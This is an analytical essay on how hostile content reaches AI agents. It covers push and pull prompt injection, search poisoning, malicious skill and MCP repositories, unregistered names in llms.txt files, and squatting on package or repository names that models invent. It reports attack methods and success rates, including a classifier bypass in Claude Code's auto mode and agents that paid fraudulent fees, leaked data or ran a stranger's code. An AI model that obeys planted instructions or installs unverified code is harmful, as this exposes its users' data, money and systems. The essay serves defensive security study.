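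Most of the difficult cases become clearer if one asks who selected the attacker's content as something to read, and when.

Lee and colleagues mention a flaw in Cursor that let an attacker steal private files, such as the keys a developer uses to log in to other machines, by writing a malicious prompt in a public issue. An issue is a bug report or request that anyone can usually add to a project's page. If the project's maintainer has an agent that reads every new issue, the attack is a push even though the issue is public, because filing it is much like sending that agent an email. If another developer's agent finds the same issue while searching for the cause of an error, the attack is a pull.

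A case from July 2026 is easier to classify. During cyber tests with internet access run by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent built on Mythos 5 apparently mistook a public project for part of its task and tried to get malicious code accepted into it. Willison quotes the institute's report, which describes an issue with a hidden injection for coding agents. The text addressed an agent that sorts the project's incoming issues, so this was a push attack even though anyone could read the issue. The institute said the agents' attempts failed.

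A malicious document uploaded to a company's knowledge base is better classed as a push than a pull. The attacker needs a way into that company's collection, and whoever set up the assistant chose the collection as a source in advance. The search only selects which passage to use. Greshake and colleagues instead treat poisoned document collections as passive, because a retrieval system has to find the text.

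The distinction between pushing and pulling is less clear with Word documents. Willison describes an attack by Håkon Måløy in which someone uses a document with hidden instructions as source material for Copilot in Microsoft Word. Copilot may then copy the instructions into the document it is helping to write, and that document can infect others. The attacker might email the first document to a victim, which would be a push. Colleagues then share the infected documents in their normal work, so the attacker no longer chooses the recipients, and Copilot doesn't choose the source. Microsoft had 144 days to work on a fix before the details came out, but Willison reports that no mitigation covers the whole class of attack.

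Some assistants automatically preview any link that appears in a conversation by loading its title and description, so a stranger's text can enter the context without anyone asking for it. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) calls this implicit prompt injection and treats it as a special kind of indirect injection. It describes ordinary indirect injection as involving material the user explicitly retrieves. That is narrower than Greshake and colleagues' original idea, which included emails that software processes by itself.

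A preview attack is a push if the attacker sent the link in a message, because the application loads any link it receives, and a pull if the agent found the link while searching. Lan and colleagues tested neither route, because the user in their experiment always supplied the link and asked for a summary. The agent, which ran on a small open model, sent sensitive data to the attacker in about 89% of runs. This is mostly evidence about what happens after the malicious text has reached the model. Lan and colleagues suggest ways to bring victims to such a page, including manipulated search results and misspelt domain names, but didn't measure how well these work.

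The open-source personal assistant OpenClaw has a component that starts actions when certain conditions are met. This removes the user's request from the sequence above, but something still determines what the agent reads. The agent is exposed to push attacks if it starts up to check new mail, and to pull attacks if it starts up to look for a cheaper hotel.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, studied assistants that make recommendations on their own initiative. The attacker was a provider that could edit only the text attached to its own product and knew nothing about the user. The text told the assistant to favour the product, connect it to what the assistant knew about the user's needs, and offer help with the next steps. Compared with neutral text, this increased how often users chose the product by 34 to 77 percentage points, depending on the test environment.

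This resembles a pull attack because the provider can use the same text on any user. But the assistant always had a shortlist of three products that included the attacker's, so the study doesn't show how a provider would get onto the shortlist. The study also used language models as the users, and real people may be harder or easier to persuade.

### Pull attacks that contain no instructions

An attacker doesn't always have to give the model instructions. Suppose a user asks an agent for an airline's refund hotline, and the agent finds a scammer's page with a false number. If the agent trusts the page, it passes on the false number as it would a real one, while following only the user's request.

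An agent can also run bad code without following anyone's malicious instructions. In August 2026, Willison wrote about Johann Rehberger's attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code was in auto mode, where a classifier allows or blocks the agent's actions so the user doesn't have to approve each one. Rehberger got the agent to download and unpack an archive, then run harmless-looking code that also ran a malicious file from the archive. Rehberger claims this works 80% of the time. In a few runs, Claude noticed the problem and tried to stop the malicious program, but auto mode blocked the attempt.

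Willison first wrote about this as prompt injection. Three days later, he added a commenter's observation that the model never followed malicious instructions from the website. Willison agreed and called it "more of a confused environment attack", because the agent's environment caused the exploit. The name echoes the confused deputy, but Rehberger's agent was wrong about what its own command would do, not about whose wishes to carry out.

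Many attacks will fall between this and an explicit order to the model. Spira and colleagues tried both a crude message to AI agents and a realistic README with no text aimed at an AI. The README's setup section led the reader to run a script that was presented as an installation check but copied passwords and access keys to the researchers' server. A human programmer might well have run it too. Both versions worked on several assistants, though not every time, and no assistant refused because of what the files contained. Spira and colleagues conclude that the download is the critical moment, because afterwards the agent treats the files with as much trust as a legitimate project's code.

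Sometimes the instructions are legitimate and only the software they lead to is malicious. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that researchers checked llms.txt files, which websites publish to help language models use their content, and found references to unclaimed names on 120 domains. An attacker could claim one of these names and, without writing any instructions, wait for agents to follow the site's own documentation to it.

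So some pull attacks are not prompt injections. Even a model that could separate instructions from data perfectly, as parameterised queries do for databases, would install a malicious package if it misidentified that package as the one the user wanted. Some pushed content also works without prompt injection, such as a forged invoice that an assistant pays. But the problem is especially serious for coding agents, because they routinely download and run other people's code.

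This also limits what tests of prompt injection can show. Earlier in August, Anthropic had published a test by an outside company in which all 720 attempts at indirect injection failed against three Claude models in auto mode. Willison wanted more independent confirmation. He imagined a package whose documentation says to fetch some files with a second package before running the tests, where the second package steals data. He wasn't sure how any version of auto mode could prevent that, since such setup instructions are common and usually harmless. Rehberger's attack didn't depend on injected instructions, so it doesn't disprove Anthropic's result, but it does show that an agent can pass a demanding injection test and still be unsafe to leave unsupervised with downloaded files.

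### The earlier shift from worms to infected web pages

Malware went through a similar change in the 2000s. A scanning worm tries one network address after another and copies itself to any computer with a flaw it can exploit. A firewall or home router can block it by refusing connections that nobody inside the network asked for. Attackers increasingly put malicious code on web pages instead and waited for people to visit. Firewalls generally allow this because the visitor's own browser requests the page.

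Security researchers at the time called this push and pull. *The Ghost in the Browser* (Provos, McNamee and colleagues, 2007) described traditional botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, as growing through push-based infection, while web-based malware followed a pull-based model. Pull gave the attacker looser feedback on how the infection was going, but it could reach many more potential victims because devices such as home routers didn't block it. A coding agent without an inbox is much like a computer behind a home router, because nobody outside can send it anything, but it regularly fetches content from outside.

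The web became a major source of infection within a few years. The antivirus company Kaspersky started monitoring websites in early 2006, after noticing that more malware was arriving through the web rather than by email or across networks. It soon found more than 53,000 sites containing malware, over 28,000 of them in the first half of 2007. Provos's blog post about his paper, also titled *The Ghost In The Browser*, reports that 450,000 of the 4.5 million web addresses his team analysed in depth were secretly installing malware. Neither figure shows how much of the whole web was infected, because both depend on which pages the researchers chose to examine. By 2008, *Ghost turns Zombie*, by Polychronakis, Mavrommatis and Provos, called the web the primary vehicle for delivering malware.

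The attackers of that period also had to get their content in front of enough people. Dhamija (2007), who summarised Provos and colleagues' paper for a web standards group, lists four ways to do this: breaking into web servers, posting on sites that accept content from users, buying or abusing advertising, and supplying small third-party add-ons that websites use. The last three can put malicious content on a popular site without breaking into it. Lan and colleagues expect attackers to reach agents similarly, through user-generated content or compromised advertising networks. Spira and colleagues' choice between an obscure page and a secured server may therefore be too stark, since an attacker may only need to control a small part of a popular page.

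Attackers also tailored pages to their visitors. Kaspersky described malicious sites that checked which browser was requesting the page. They sent Internet Explorer and Firefox attacks written for each browser, and sent less common browsers a page designed to trick the user. Paul's page similarly singled out Claude.

The comparison is weaker when it comes to fixes. Many infected pages exploited a browser bug that the browser's maker could repair. An agent that reads a README and runs the setup script is working as designed, so there may be no comparable bug to fix. The other method in Dhamija's summary, in which the page tricked the user into allowing the installation, is a closer match. An agent can now make that decision for the user, often after choosing the page as well.

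## How do planted pages and repositories get found by agents?

An agent with a search tool can reach most of the public internet, but it opens only a handful of pages for any one request, so the attacker's page has to be among them. Spira and colleagues describe a trade-off between an obscure page, which the agent is less likely to open, and a popular one, which is well guarded.

Suppose users give their agents *N* requests for which the attacker's content might seem relevant. If *a* is the arrival rate and *c* the compliance rate, the attacker can expect about

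*N* × *a* × *c*

successful attacks. Someone who emails one victim has a small *N* and a fairly good *a*. Someone who publishes a page may have an *N* in the millions, but with an arrival rate of one in 100,000 and a compliance rate of one half, a million requests yield five victims.

Ordinary published files can receive very few requests. Websites publish llms.txt files for language models to read, and Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing tools, used its customers' server logs to study them in *97% of llms.txt Files Never Get Read (137,000 Sites Analyzed)*. According to Search Engine Journal's *97% Of LLMS.txt Files Got No Requests, Ahrefs Data Shows*, about 38,000 of the domains had a valid file, and only about 1,100 of those files received any request in May 2026. Coding agents made 10% of the requests. The bots that fetch pages for ChatGPT and Perplexity made about 1%, fewer than research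 crawlers did. The largest research crawler identified itself as a survey of prompt injection.

Agents may find an ordinary web page more easily than an llms.txt file, because the page can turn up in search results without the agent looking for a special file. Common Crawl, which runs a public archive of the web, points out that crawlers don't have to read llms.txt. However, these were established websites, and an attacker's new page would not have the same presence on the web.

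### From a query to the context

When a user asks an agent something that needs a web search, the attacker's page has to get through several rounds of selection:

1. The model turns the user's request into a search query.
2. A search engine ranks the pages that match and returns a short list of titles, addresses and extracts.
3. The model chooses which of these to open.
4. The application puts the page into the context. If the page is long, it may include only the passages closest to the question.

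A malicious passage's arrival rate is the product of its chances at each step. Suppose, using made-up but plausible numbers, that a page appears in the results for one relevant query in 50, the model opens it one time in five when it appears, and the passage survives the last step half the time. The arrival rate is then 0.02 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.002, or one in 500.

Search engines rank pages partly by how well their words match the query and partly by signs that other people trust them, such as links from other sites. A new page has no such links, but its author can try to compensate by filling it with keywords and misleading descriptions. This practice, known as search poisoning, is much older than language models.

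Selecting passages by similarity works differently. A typical system scores the question *q* and a passage *p*, each a list of numbers, by the angle between them:

similarity(*q*, *p*) = (*q* · *p*) / (|*q*| |*p*|)

The retriever then keeps the *k* passages with the highest scores, where *k* might be five or ten. A planted passage has to outscore all but *k* − 1 of the other passages, rather than reach a fixed score. That is easy when nobody else has written about the subject, but it gets harder as more people do. Aim Labs' email to Copilot only had to compete with one organisation's mail and files, whereas almost any common question already has plenty of good matches on the open web. The attacker's instructions also take up room in the passage and tend to make it less similar to an innocent question.

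Many laboratory studies, including those by Lan and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, leave out this contest, so an attacker can learn little about *a* from their high success rates.

### Planted instructions on the open web

Google searched for instructions aimed at AI systems in Common Crawl's archive of monthly snapshots, each covering two to three billion pages. It first filtered for phrases typical of injections, but most matches were articles explaining prompt injection. Google then used its Gemini model to assess whether the suspicious text fitted the rest of the page, and people checked the results.

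Much of what remained was fairly harmless. Some authors wanted visiting assistants to change their tone, and others asked them to add useful context to their summaries. Businesses tried to get assistants to recommend them over competitors, in at least one case with text that an automated marketing tool seemed to have produced. One site tried to send AI visitors to a page that never finishes loading.

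Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data and several to make the agent delete the user's files. It thought the deletion attempts were unlikely to succeed and that most of the authors were running experiments or playing pranks. It saw no significant use of the stronger data-theft techniques that security researchers published in 2025.

The most widely repeated figure from Google's scan is a 32% relative increase in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the number of pages behind it, so readers can't tell whether the count rose from 100 to 132 or from 100,000 to 132,000. The scan also leaves out most social media and may miss injections that avoid the usual phrases. The increase probably does show growing interest, but it only measures attempts, because a page can be in an archive without any agent having read it.

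Forcepoint, which sells security products, looked for similar phrases on live sites. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani describes one page that contains instructions for an agent to send $5,000 through PayPal, including which buttons to press, another that tries to make a coding agent delete what looks like a backup folder, and a third that steers agents towards a donation link. These instructions would do real damage if an agent with the right tools obeyed them.

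Other pages on the list seem less like serious attacks. One contains a request for a poem about corn, and another has instructions to include the word "cows" and credit the site's author in any summary. A page with a request for a secret key also has an instruction not to reveal a "flag", the term hacking competitions use for the prize hidden in a puzzle. Sewani reads a comment labelled "AI funnies" as cover for an attack, though it could also be the site owner's joke. He also takes similar wording on different sites as a sign of organised tooling, but people could have copied the jokes from each other.

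Sewani concludes that in every case "a real-world action executes", but his report documents the text on the pages and doesn't show any agent acting on it.

Common Crawl's own check of llms.txt files found even less. Search Engine Journal's *Some Sites Use llms.txt Like robots.txt, Common Crawl Finds* reports that ten of more than 500,000 files matched the strictest test for instructions aimed at the model. Four were real injections, each put there to make a point. But an attacker who wants agents to do harm may have little reason to use such recognisable phrases, and a file that names a malicious package would not match the test.

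### Two campaigns that used search poisoning

Most pages in these scans relied on visitors happening to find them. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns in which attackers also worked to get their pages found. Zscaler sells cloud security, including detection of these sites.

The first site posed as documentation for a fake Python library. Hidden text and metadata told visiting agents that they could fix an error by paying $3 for a developer licence, by card or in cryptocurrency. The metadata used a format that helps search engines interpret a page, and Zscaler suspects that some agents give this metadata more weight than ordinary text. The same attacker had ten GitHub repositories that linked to similar sites.

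Zscaler shows the site at the top of the search results for its fake library, but the attacker had little competition for that name, and few users would have a reason to ask for it. The page's keywords also targeted common questions about installing packages and fixing errors, which would reach far more potential victims, but Zscaler gives no ranking for those. The repositories may have been a way to create demand, since a developer who came across one could send an agent to look up the library. As with websites, an obscure search term is easier for an attacker to target but reaches fewer users.

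Zscaler tested what an agent would do once it arrived. It built one with browsing and payment tools and no spending limit, then ran it in a sandbox with 26 models. Four made the payment: Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, Llama 3.2 90B Vision Instruct, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler says its tests demonstrate "measurable real-world impact", but the agent was Zscaler's own and no real money was at risk.

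The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the page asked for, and Zscaler thinks they may have come from earlier attacks. Even a payment of the right size wouldn't have shown that an agent made it, because the page offered human visitors the same payment options. Zscaler's account doesn't show any loss by an agent's user, although the AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, says the campaigns resulted in financial losses.

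The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Many people search for DeBank, but here the attacker had to compete with the real site. The attacker filled the fake site's title and description with DeBank-related keywords, and used hidden text to tell language models that it was the official site and that they should rank it first.

Hidden text of this kind has no effect until a model reads it, so it probably does little for a page's position in a conventional search engine. It could matter afterwards, when an agent has several pages in its context and must decide which to trust. Zscaler tested that decision on 26 models, again by supplying the pages itself:

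| What the model had to compare | Models that accepted the fake site |
|---|---|
| The fake site and the official site | None |
| The fake site and other sources, without the official address | GPT-5.4 |
| The fake site alone | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

With so few failures, the difference between the conditions could partly be chance. But it makes sense that the real site would help, because it competes with the fake for a place in the results and, if the agent reads both, gives the model something to check the fake against.

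### Marketplaces for skills and tools

Agents also search for software that gives them new abilities, such as skills and MCP servers. A skill is a package of instructions, often with scripts, for a particular task. An MCP server is a program that connects an agent to an outside service such as Gmail, using a standard called the Model Context Protocol. People publish both on GitHub, and public registries list them.

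A malicious package is easier to find in these registries than a page is on the web as a whole, since a search for a connector to one particular service may return only a few matches. The registries are also young. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) notes that skill authors publish without several of the routine checks that keep versions with known flaws out of older software ecosystems. Those checks wouldn't necessarily stop an attacker whose package is malicious from the start. According to the same study, the model reads a skill's instruction file every time it uses the skill. Once installed, a malicious skill doesn't have to be found again for each new request, as a web page does.

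Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) reports the largest operation of this kind so far. Island, which sells a browser for businesses, traced about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories to a campaign called FakeGit. For years, FakeGit has copied or invented software projects and attached malware that steals passwords and active login sessions. In a wave that peaked in April 2026, more than 800 of its repositories posed as skills or MCP servers.

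FakeGit imitated the signs people use to judge a project. One repository copied the name of a skill collection with more than 67,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes. The copy had 63 stars, enough to look established to someone who doesn't know the original. One account name differed from a real developer's by a single character.

Island also counted more than 600 listings of these repositories in public registries. It couldn't tell whether the attackers had submitted them or the registries had collected them automatically. Some registries reprinted the whole README, including the attacker's download link, so the attacker's text appeared on better-known sites without anyone breaking into them.

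Island then asked three assistants for software without giving them any links:

- Claude Code, asked for a free skill for cinematic prompts and how to install it, searched the web and opened two repositories. It recommended the harmless one but offered the malicious one as an alternative and repeated its installation steps. These included clicking past a security warning.
- Gemini, asked for a link to a free MCP server for Walmart, put a malicious repository first.
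- ChatGPT, given the same request, listed the same repository among three options and called it the best place to start.

In other runs, Claude looked more closely at the repository's contents and refused to recommend it. Island doesn't report how many times it ran each request.

The Walmart repository had only five stars, so popularity can't explain why the assistant suggested it. The repository probably came up because it matched an unusual request almost word for word and had few rivals. The tests show that an agent can find planted software with no help from the attacker. They don't show how often that happens, because Island already knew which malicious repositories existed when it wrote the requests, and real users may rarely ask for these things. In all three tests, the assistant gave a link or instructions to a person, who would still have had to download and run the file.

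Island measured more than 14 million downloads from about 200 FakeGit repositories, an average of roughly 70,000 each. That total covers the wider operation, including many projects unrelated to AI agents. It also doesn't distinguish downloads by people from downloads by agents or automated scanners, or show whether anybody ran the files. FakeGit has very likely harmed many people, but it is unknown how many of them were harmed through an agent.

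### Unclaimed names on trusted websites

An attacker can also reach a popular page's readers without changing the page, if it already points to something nobody owns. This is the weakness behind the unclaimed llms.txt names that TechRadar reported in August 2026.

Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* names the researchers' company as Pandex. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) quotes a news report that describes it as a stealth start-up in Israel. The researchers scanned 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms, and found 8,265 llms.txt files and longer variants of them. On 120 sites, about 2% of the domains, a file pointed to at least one unregistered software package or domain name.

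Xakep's *Ошибки в llms.txt вынуждают Claude, Codex и Hermes запускать чужой код* (2026), a Russian trade report, counts 227 such instructions, while Tom's Hardware counts 237 references in 8,565 files. The causes listed by TechRadar are mostly mundane: typing and copying errors, packages that their owners had renamed or abandoned, and documentation containing names that a language model may have invented.

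The researchers registered a handful of the free names and published harmless packages under them that contacted the researchers' server when run. Within an hour, a computer at a Fortune 500 company had contacted the server, and a few dozen more responses followed from other companies. Tom's Hardware reports that the first response came in four minutes. Automated scanners also download new packages, so speed alone is weak evidence that agents installed these, but Xakep reports that further analysis linked the installations to Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes.

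Real agents ran a stranger's code inside companies that hadn't agreed to any test, which is much stronger evidence than a scan for suspicious phrases. The code was harmless, but the researchers could have published harmful code instead.

In Ahrefs' data, 97% of llms.txt files got no visitors, but visits are very unevenly spread across sites, which can explain why agents still responded so quickly. A coding agent has no reason to visit most websites, but it will look up the documentation of a product that its user wants to build with. In the researchers' test, the user asked for a small project based on a vendor's documentation and never mentioned llms.txt. The agent ran the planted package in about 30% to 90% of runs, depending on the model.

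Unclaimed names weaken Spira and colleagues' trade-off considerably. An attacker who registers a name that a trusted company's website already refers to gets readers from that website. But these opportunities depend on other people's mistakes, only one person can claim each name, and the website's owner can remove the reference once somebody notices it.

At least one real attacker got to an unregistered package name before the researchers did. A command in the llms.txt file of Clerk, which provides login systems for other websites, relied on that name, and the attacker had registered it and uploaded malware. Clerk corrected the file after the researchers warned it. According to Xakep, Clerk said that agents which had already installed its own version of the tool were safe, but others could have downloaded the malware. Mondo's *Popularni AI agenti uhvaćeni u opasnom propustu*, a regional news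 report, says it isn't known whether anyone was infected.

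## How do names that models invent lead agents to attackers?

The unclaimed names in companies' llms.txt files were published mistakes, but a language model can also make this kind of mistake on the spot. When a user asks for a project, package or skill that the model doesn't know, the model may invent a plausible name or address, called a hallucinated identifier. If nobody owns the name, the download fails. But if agents are likely to request it, an attacker may have registered it in advance, which security researchers call squatting.

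An attacker who does this doesn't have to compete for a place in search results, because the agent goes straight to the attacker's files. Spira and colleagues named their version of the attack HalluSquatting and tested it on GitHub repositories and skills for personal assistants.

### Why a model fills in an address it doesn't know

If a user asks for a GitHub project by name alone, the model has to supply the owner's part of the address. This is easy for a project that was famous before the model's training ended, because the model has seen the full address many times and the real owner is by far the most likely text to come next. The model has learned no such link for a newer project. Sometimes it leaves an obvious blank or calls a search tool. Otherwise it writes a plausible owner's name, because nearly every download command it has seen had an owner's name in that position.

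The guesses repeat because the model has little to base them on except the project's name. Many projects have a GitHub account named after them, so a sensible guess is to use the project's name for both the account and the repository. Another is to use the account of a large company that publishes similar software. Models from different companies often make the same guess, probably because they learn from much of the same public text.

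Attackers depend on this repetition because they couldn't register every name in advance if a model invented a different owner each time. Popular new projects suit them best, because many people ask for these projects and they appeared after the models' training ended.

When an agent guesses the address of a repository that doesn't exist, GitHub normally returns an error, and the agent can then look for the right one. Once an attacker owns that address, the download succeeds and the agent gets no error.

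### Typosquatting and slopsquatting

Squatting on mistaken names is much older than language models. In typosquatting, an attacker registers a misspelling of a popular name and waits for people to make that typing mistake. Developpez.com's *HalluSquatting*, a French news report, describes a 2016 test in which other people's computers ran a student's 214 look-alike software packages more than 45,000 times.

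Programmers download packages (bundles of reusable code) from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Churilov (2026) notes in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* that anyone with an email address can upload to either registry, and that neither reviews a first upload.

In slopsquatting, an attacker registers a package name that models tend to invent when they write code, then waits for somebody to install it. The attack exploits a model's mistakes rather than a person's typing errors. ITPro's *Hackers take advantage of AI hallucinations to sneak malicious software packages* describes early work on this by Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security. His work followed a 2023 investigation into the packages that models recommend.

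In the first large measurement of invented package names, Spracklen and colleagues (2025) had 16 models from 2023 and 2024 write 576,000 pieces of code. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The models invented 205,474 different names, and 81% of those names each came from only one model.

Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named didn't exist. DeepSeek, the only open model, had a rate of 4.8%, about the same as Gemini's and slightly below GPT's. The large gap between open and commercial models has therefore closed, at least among leading models. But the best rate has barely changed, from 3.59% for GPT-4 Turbo in the earlier study to 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Churilov's figures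 replace higher ones from earlier versions of the paper, which had counted some correct code as mistakes.

All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registered one of them could in principle catch users of any of the five models. But the registries already block some of these names. PyPI's security team said its rules left only 41 of the more than 100 Python names on an earlier list open to registration. Just over half of the 104 names differ from a real package's name by one character, so slopsquatting and typosquatting overlap considerably.

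Few people seem to be registering invented package names so far. Within about six months, somebody had registered 25 of the 2,282 names in Churilov's data, or about 1%, and at least one of those packages contained malware. The list of shared names was accidentally public during that time. Outsiders registered the published names no more often than the unpublished ones, but the numbers are too small to rule out a modest effect from publication. The models also still suggest at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it, which is more worrying.

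An invented name can also spread beyond the answer it first appeared in. The news site Forkast reports that Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security found a made-up npm package name that had spread to 237 code projects through AI-written instructions. An agent that reads those instructions can request the package without inventing the name itself.

### Wrong owners for new projects

Churilov's rates are low partly because most code uses well-known packages. In a harder test, Spira and colleagues gave six models only the names of 15 GitHub projects and asked for a command to download each one, repeating every request 100 times per model. The models, two each from the Gemini, GPT and Claude families, had no search tool.

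Ten of the projects dated from 2025 and were trending on GitHub. The models gave the wrong owner for these in 92.4% of queries, and in 53 of the 60 combinations of model and project they never gave the right owner. For the other five projects, from 2013 to 2018, the models were wrong in 0.9% of queries.

The old projects were also more famous, which could explain some of the gap. Each had more than 180,000 stars, while the new ones had roughly 8,000 to 51,000. Testing old but obscure projects would have separated the effects of age and fame. Still, the new projects that models got right all came out before those models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, always gave the correct owners for two projects from January and February 2025.

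Vendors have since released newer models whose training data may well include all ten projects. But the same problem arises with projects released after those models were trained, so the finding should hold for longer than the individual rates.

### Why an attacker can use only some of the wrong answers

An attacker can't use most of these wrong addresses. Across the 6,000 queries about new projects, the models gave an address that somebody could register in 1,602, or 27%. That is about 29% of the wrong answers. The others mostly fell into two groups:

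- **Accounts that already exist.** Depending on the model, 34% to 64% of the addresses named a real GitHub account that had nothing to do with the project. Only the holder of an account can add a repository to it. The user might get an error, or download a stranger's project of the same name, but an attacker can't arrange this in advance.
- **Placeholders.** Up to 12% of a model's responses had a generic word where the owner's name should be, as an instruction manual might. The download then fails.

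A model's error rate is therefore a poor guide to how useful its errors are to an attacker. For four of the ten new projects, Claude Opus 4.5's most frequent answer was Anthropic's own GitHub account, which is wrong but fairly safe because only Anthropic can publish there. The two GPT models used the project's name as the owner's name in almost half of their addresses, compared with 10% to 16% for the Claude models. An account with that name often doesn't exist yet, so an attacker could register it.

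How often the same wrong answer recurs also varies. Over 100 queries about a new project, a model gave about 30 different addresses on average, but in 26 of the 60 combinations a single address made up more than half of the answers, and in 12 it made up at least 90%.

To find names that would work across models, Spira and colleagues measured how often each of the six models gave each address, then averaged those rates. For five of the ten projects, an attacker could register the top-ranked address, which appeared in an average of 23% to 35% of answers, depending on the project. For the other five, the highest-ranked address that an attacker could register came between seventh and tenth.

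Spira and colleagues also claim that registering the five most common addresses for a project would intercept up to 84% of the wrong answers. But the 84% comes from a project whose most common address was its real one. The first address available to register ranked tenth, so an attacker couldn't have registered any of the top five.

The study's abstract gives a hallucination rate of up to 85% for repositories, but its main text gives up to 100%. The Hacker News interpreted the 85% as how often assistants gave the *same* wrong name, rather than how often they were wrong. The 27% is more useful than either peak because it covers all ten projects and counts only names that were available.

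### What a web search changes

Those figures describe models working from memory. A coding agent can usually look a project up, and Spira and colleagues tested whether it does so with Cursor CLI, a version of Cursor that runs in a terminal. They used five new projects, three models and several ways of wording the request:

| | Right address | Wrong address |
|---|---|---|
| Agent searched the web first | 877 (93.4%) | 62 (6.6%) |
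| Agent didn't search | 4 (0.9%) | 438 (99.1%) |

The agent searched in about two-thirds of the 1,381 runs that produced an address. Overall, 36% of the addresses were wrong, and nearly nine in ten of the wrong ones came from runs without a search.

The agent decided when to search, so this wasn't a controlled comparison. It might have searched more often when the project was easy to find, but the difference is too large for that to explain much of it, and the models had little memory of these projects to rely on when they didn't search. Searching works well here because the user has named a real project, and its page in the results shows the owner.

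Searching helps less when several projects have similar names. For one project in the test, models that searched every time still picked the wrong repository in about half of the runs.

Small changes in wording also affected whether an agent searched. These are the results for one trending project, with 20 runs for each combination:

| Request | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
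| Clone the project | Searched 94%, wrong 6% | Searched 0%, wrong 100% | Searched 94%, wrong 6% |
| Print a command to clone it | Searched 10%, wrong 90% | Searched 80%, wrong 20% | Searched 0%, wrong 100% |

Gemini and GPT may have treated the first request as a job to carry out and the second as a writing task, but Sonnet did the opposite. A user can't be expected to know which wording is safe with which model.

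The risk also depends on the application running the model. Google's Gemini CLI, running Gemini 2.5 Flash, searched in only about 15% of its runs on the ten new projects. In 26% of all runs, it gave an address that an attacker could register. Cursor CLI was much safer with most models on the same projects. Four of them gave wrong addresses in only 1.5% to 8% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.5 made no mistakes in 155 valid runs. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gave wrong addresses in 71.5% of cases, exactly the cases where it didn't search.

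A software update can quickly change how often an agent searches and how often it gives a wrong address. With Gemini 3 Flash, the January 2026 version of Cursor CLI searched in 5% to 15% of runs and gave wrong addresses in 65% to 75%. By April, a newer version with the same model searched in 95% of runs when asked to clone the project, and gave wrong addresses in fewer than 6%. When asked to print the command, it still gave wrong addresses in 90% of runs.

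### Skills with two names

Models make mistakes with skills for a different reason. ClawHub, the official skill marketplace for the OpenClaw assistant, lists more than 56,000 skills, each with a display name for people and a unique short identifier for software. When a user asks for a skill by its display name, the assistant has to work out the identifier.

Spira and colleagues found two ways an assistant can get a skill's name wrong. It may drop a word from the name, especially "skill". Or, when the display name has little in common with the identifier, it may turn the display name into an identifier that doesn't exist. The assistant can make either mistake whether or not the skill is new.

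The researchers tested 14 skills, ten times each, with OpenClaw running Claude Sonnet 4.6. In 127 of the 140 trials, or 91%, the assistant chose an identifier that an attacker could register, and in the other 13 it chose the right one. But they picked these skills because their names seemed likely to cause such mistakes. The 91% measures how often assistants get awkward names wrong, and an ordinary skill with matching names should be much safer.

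Some of the awkward names belong to popular skills. One skill in the test was the second most downloaded on ClawHub, with 212,000 installations. Four models each tried to install it ten times and never chose the right skill. In 38 of the 40 attempts, they chose the same unclaimed identifier. Two other assistants that install skills from ClawHub, ZeroClaw and NanoClaw, made similar mistakes.

ClawHub's instructions seem to cause much of the word-dropping. The assistant reads an installation guide from ClawHub with each request, and the guide uses the word "skill" so often that models apparently treat it as filler. Spira and colleagues gave the guide to six models and asked for the right installation command. The models dropped the word in 48 of 60 answers. After the researchers replaced the word throughout the guide, the models dropped it in 17 of 60. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped it every time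 with both versions of the guide.

Searching the ClawHub marketplace didn't always lead to the real skill, whereas a web search for a GitHub project usually finds the real one. Three skills had Chinese documentation, and ClawHub's search left them out of the top ten results for English requests. The researchers' test copies ranked first, with scores more than twice those of the runners-up.

### From the wrong name to the attacker's code

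A wrong address harms the user only if the agent acts on what it downloads. Spira and colleagues tested the whole attack on six coding assistants, with 20 trials for each combination of application and attack. They registered the address that models most often invented for one trending project, then asked each assistant to clone that project. For personal assistants, they used a skill instead of a project and ran ten trials.

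In one version of the attack, the agent had to run the attacker's code. In the other, it had to misuse its own tools, for example by sending the conversation to the attacker. These are the overall success rates:

| Application and model | Ran the attacker's code | Misused the agent's own tools |
|---|---|---|
| **Coding assistants** | | |
| Cursor, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25% | Not tested |
| Cursor, GPT-5.2 Codex | Not tested | 20% |
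| Cursor CLI, Grok Code | 30% | Not tested |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 | 20% | 35% |
| Windsurf, SWE-1.5 | 65% | Not tested |
| Copilot Chat, GPT-4.1 | 35% | Not tested |
| Cline, KAT-Coder-Pro V1 | 45% | Not tested |
| **Personal assistants** | | |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 Codex | 40% | 100% |
| OpenClaw, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% |
| OpenClaw, Claude Opus 4.6 | 80% | 80% |
| ZeroClaw, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% |
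| NanoClaw, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% |

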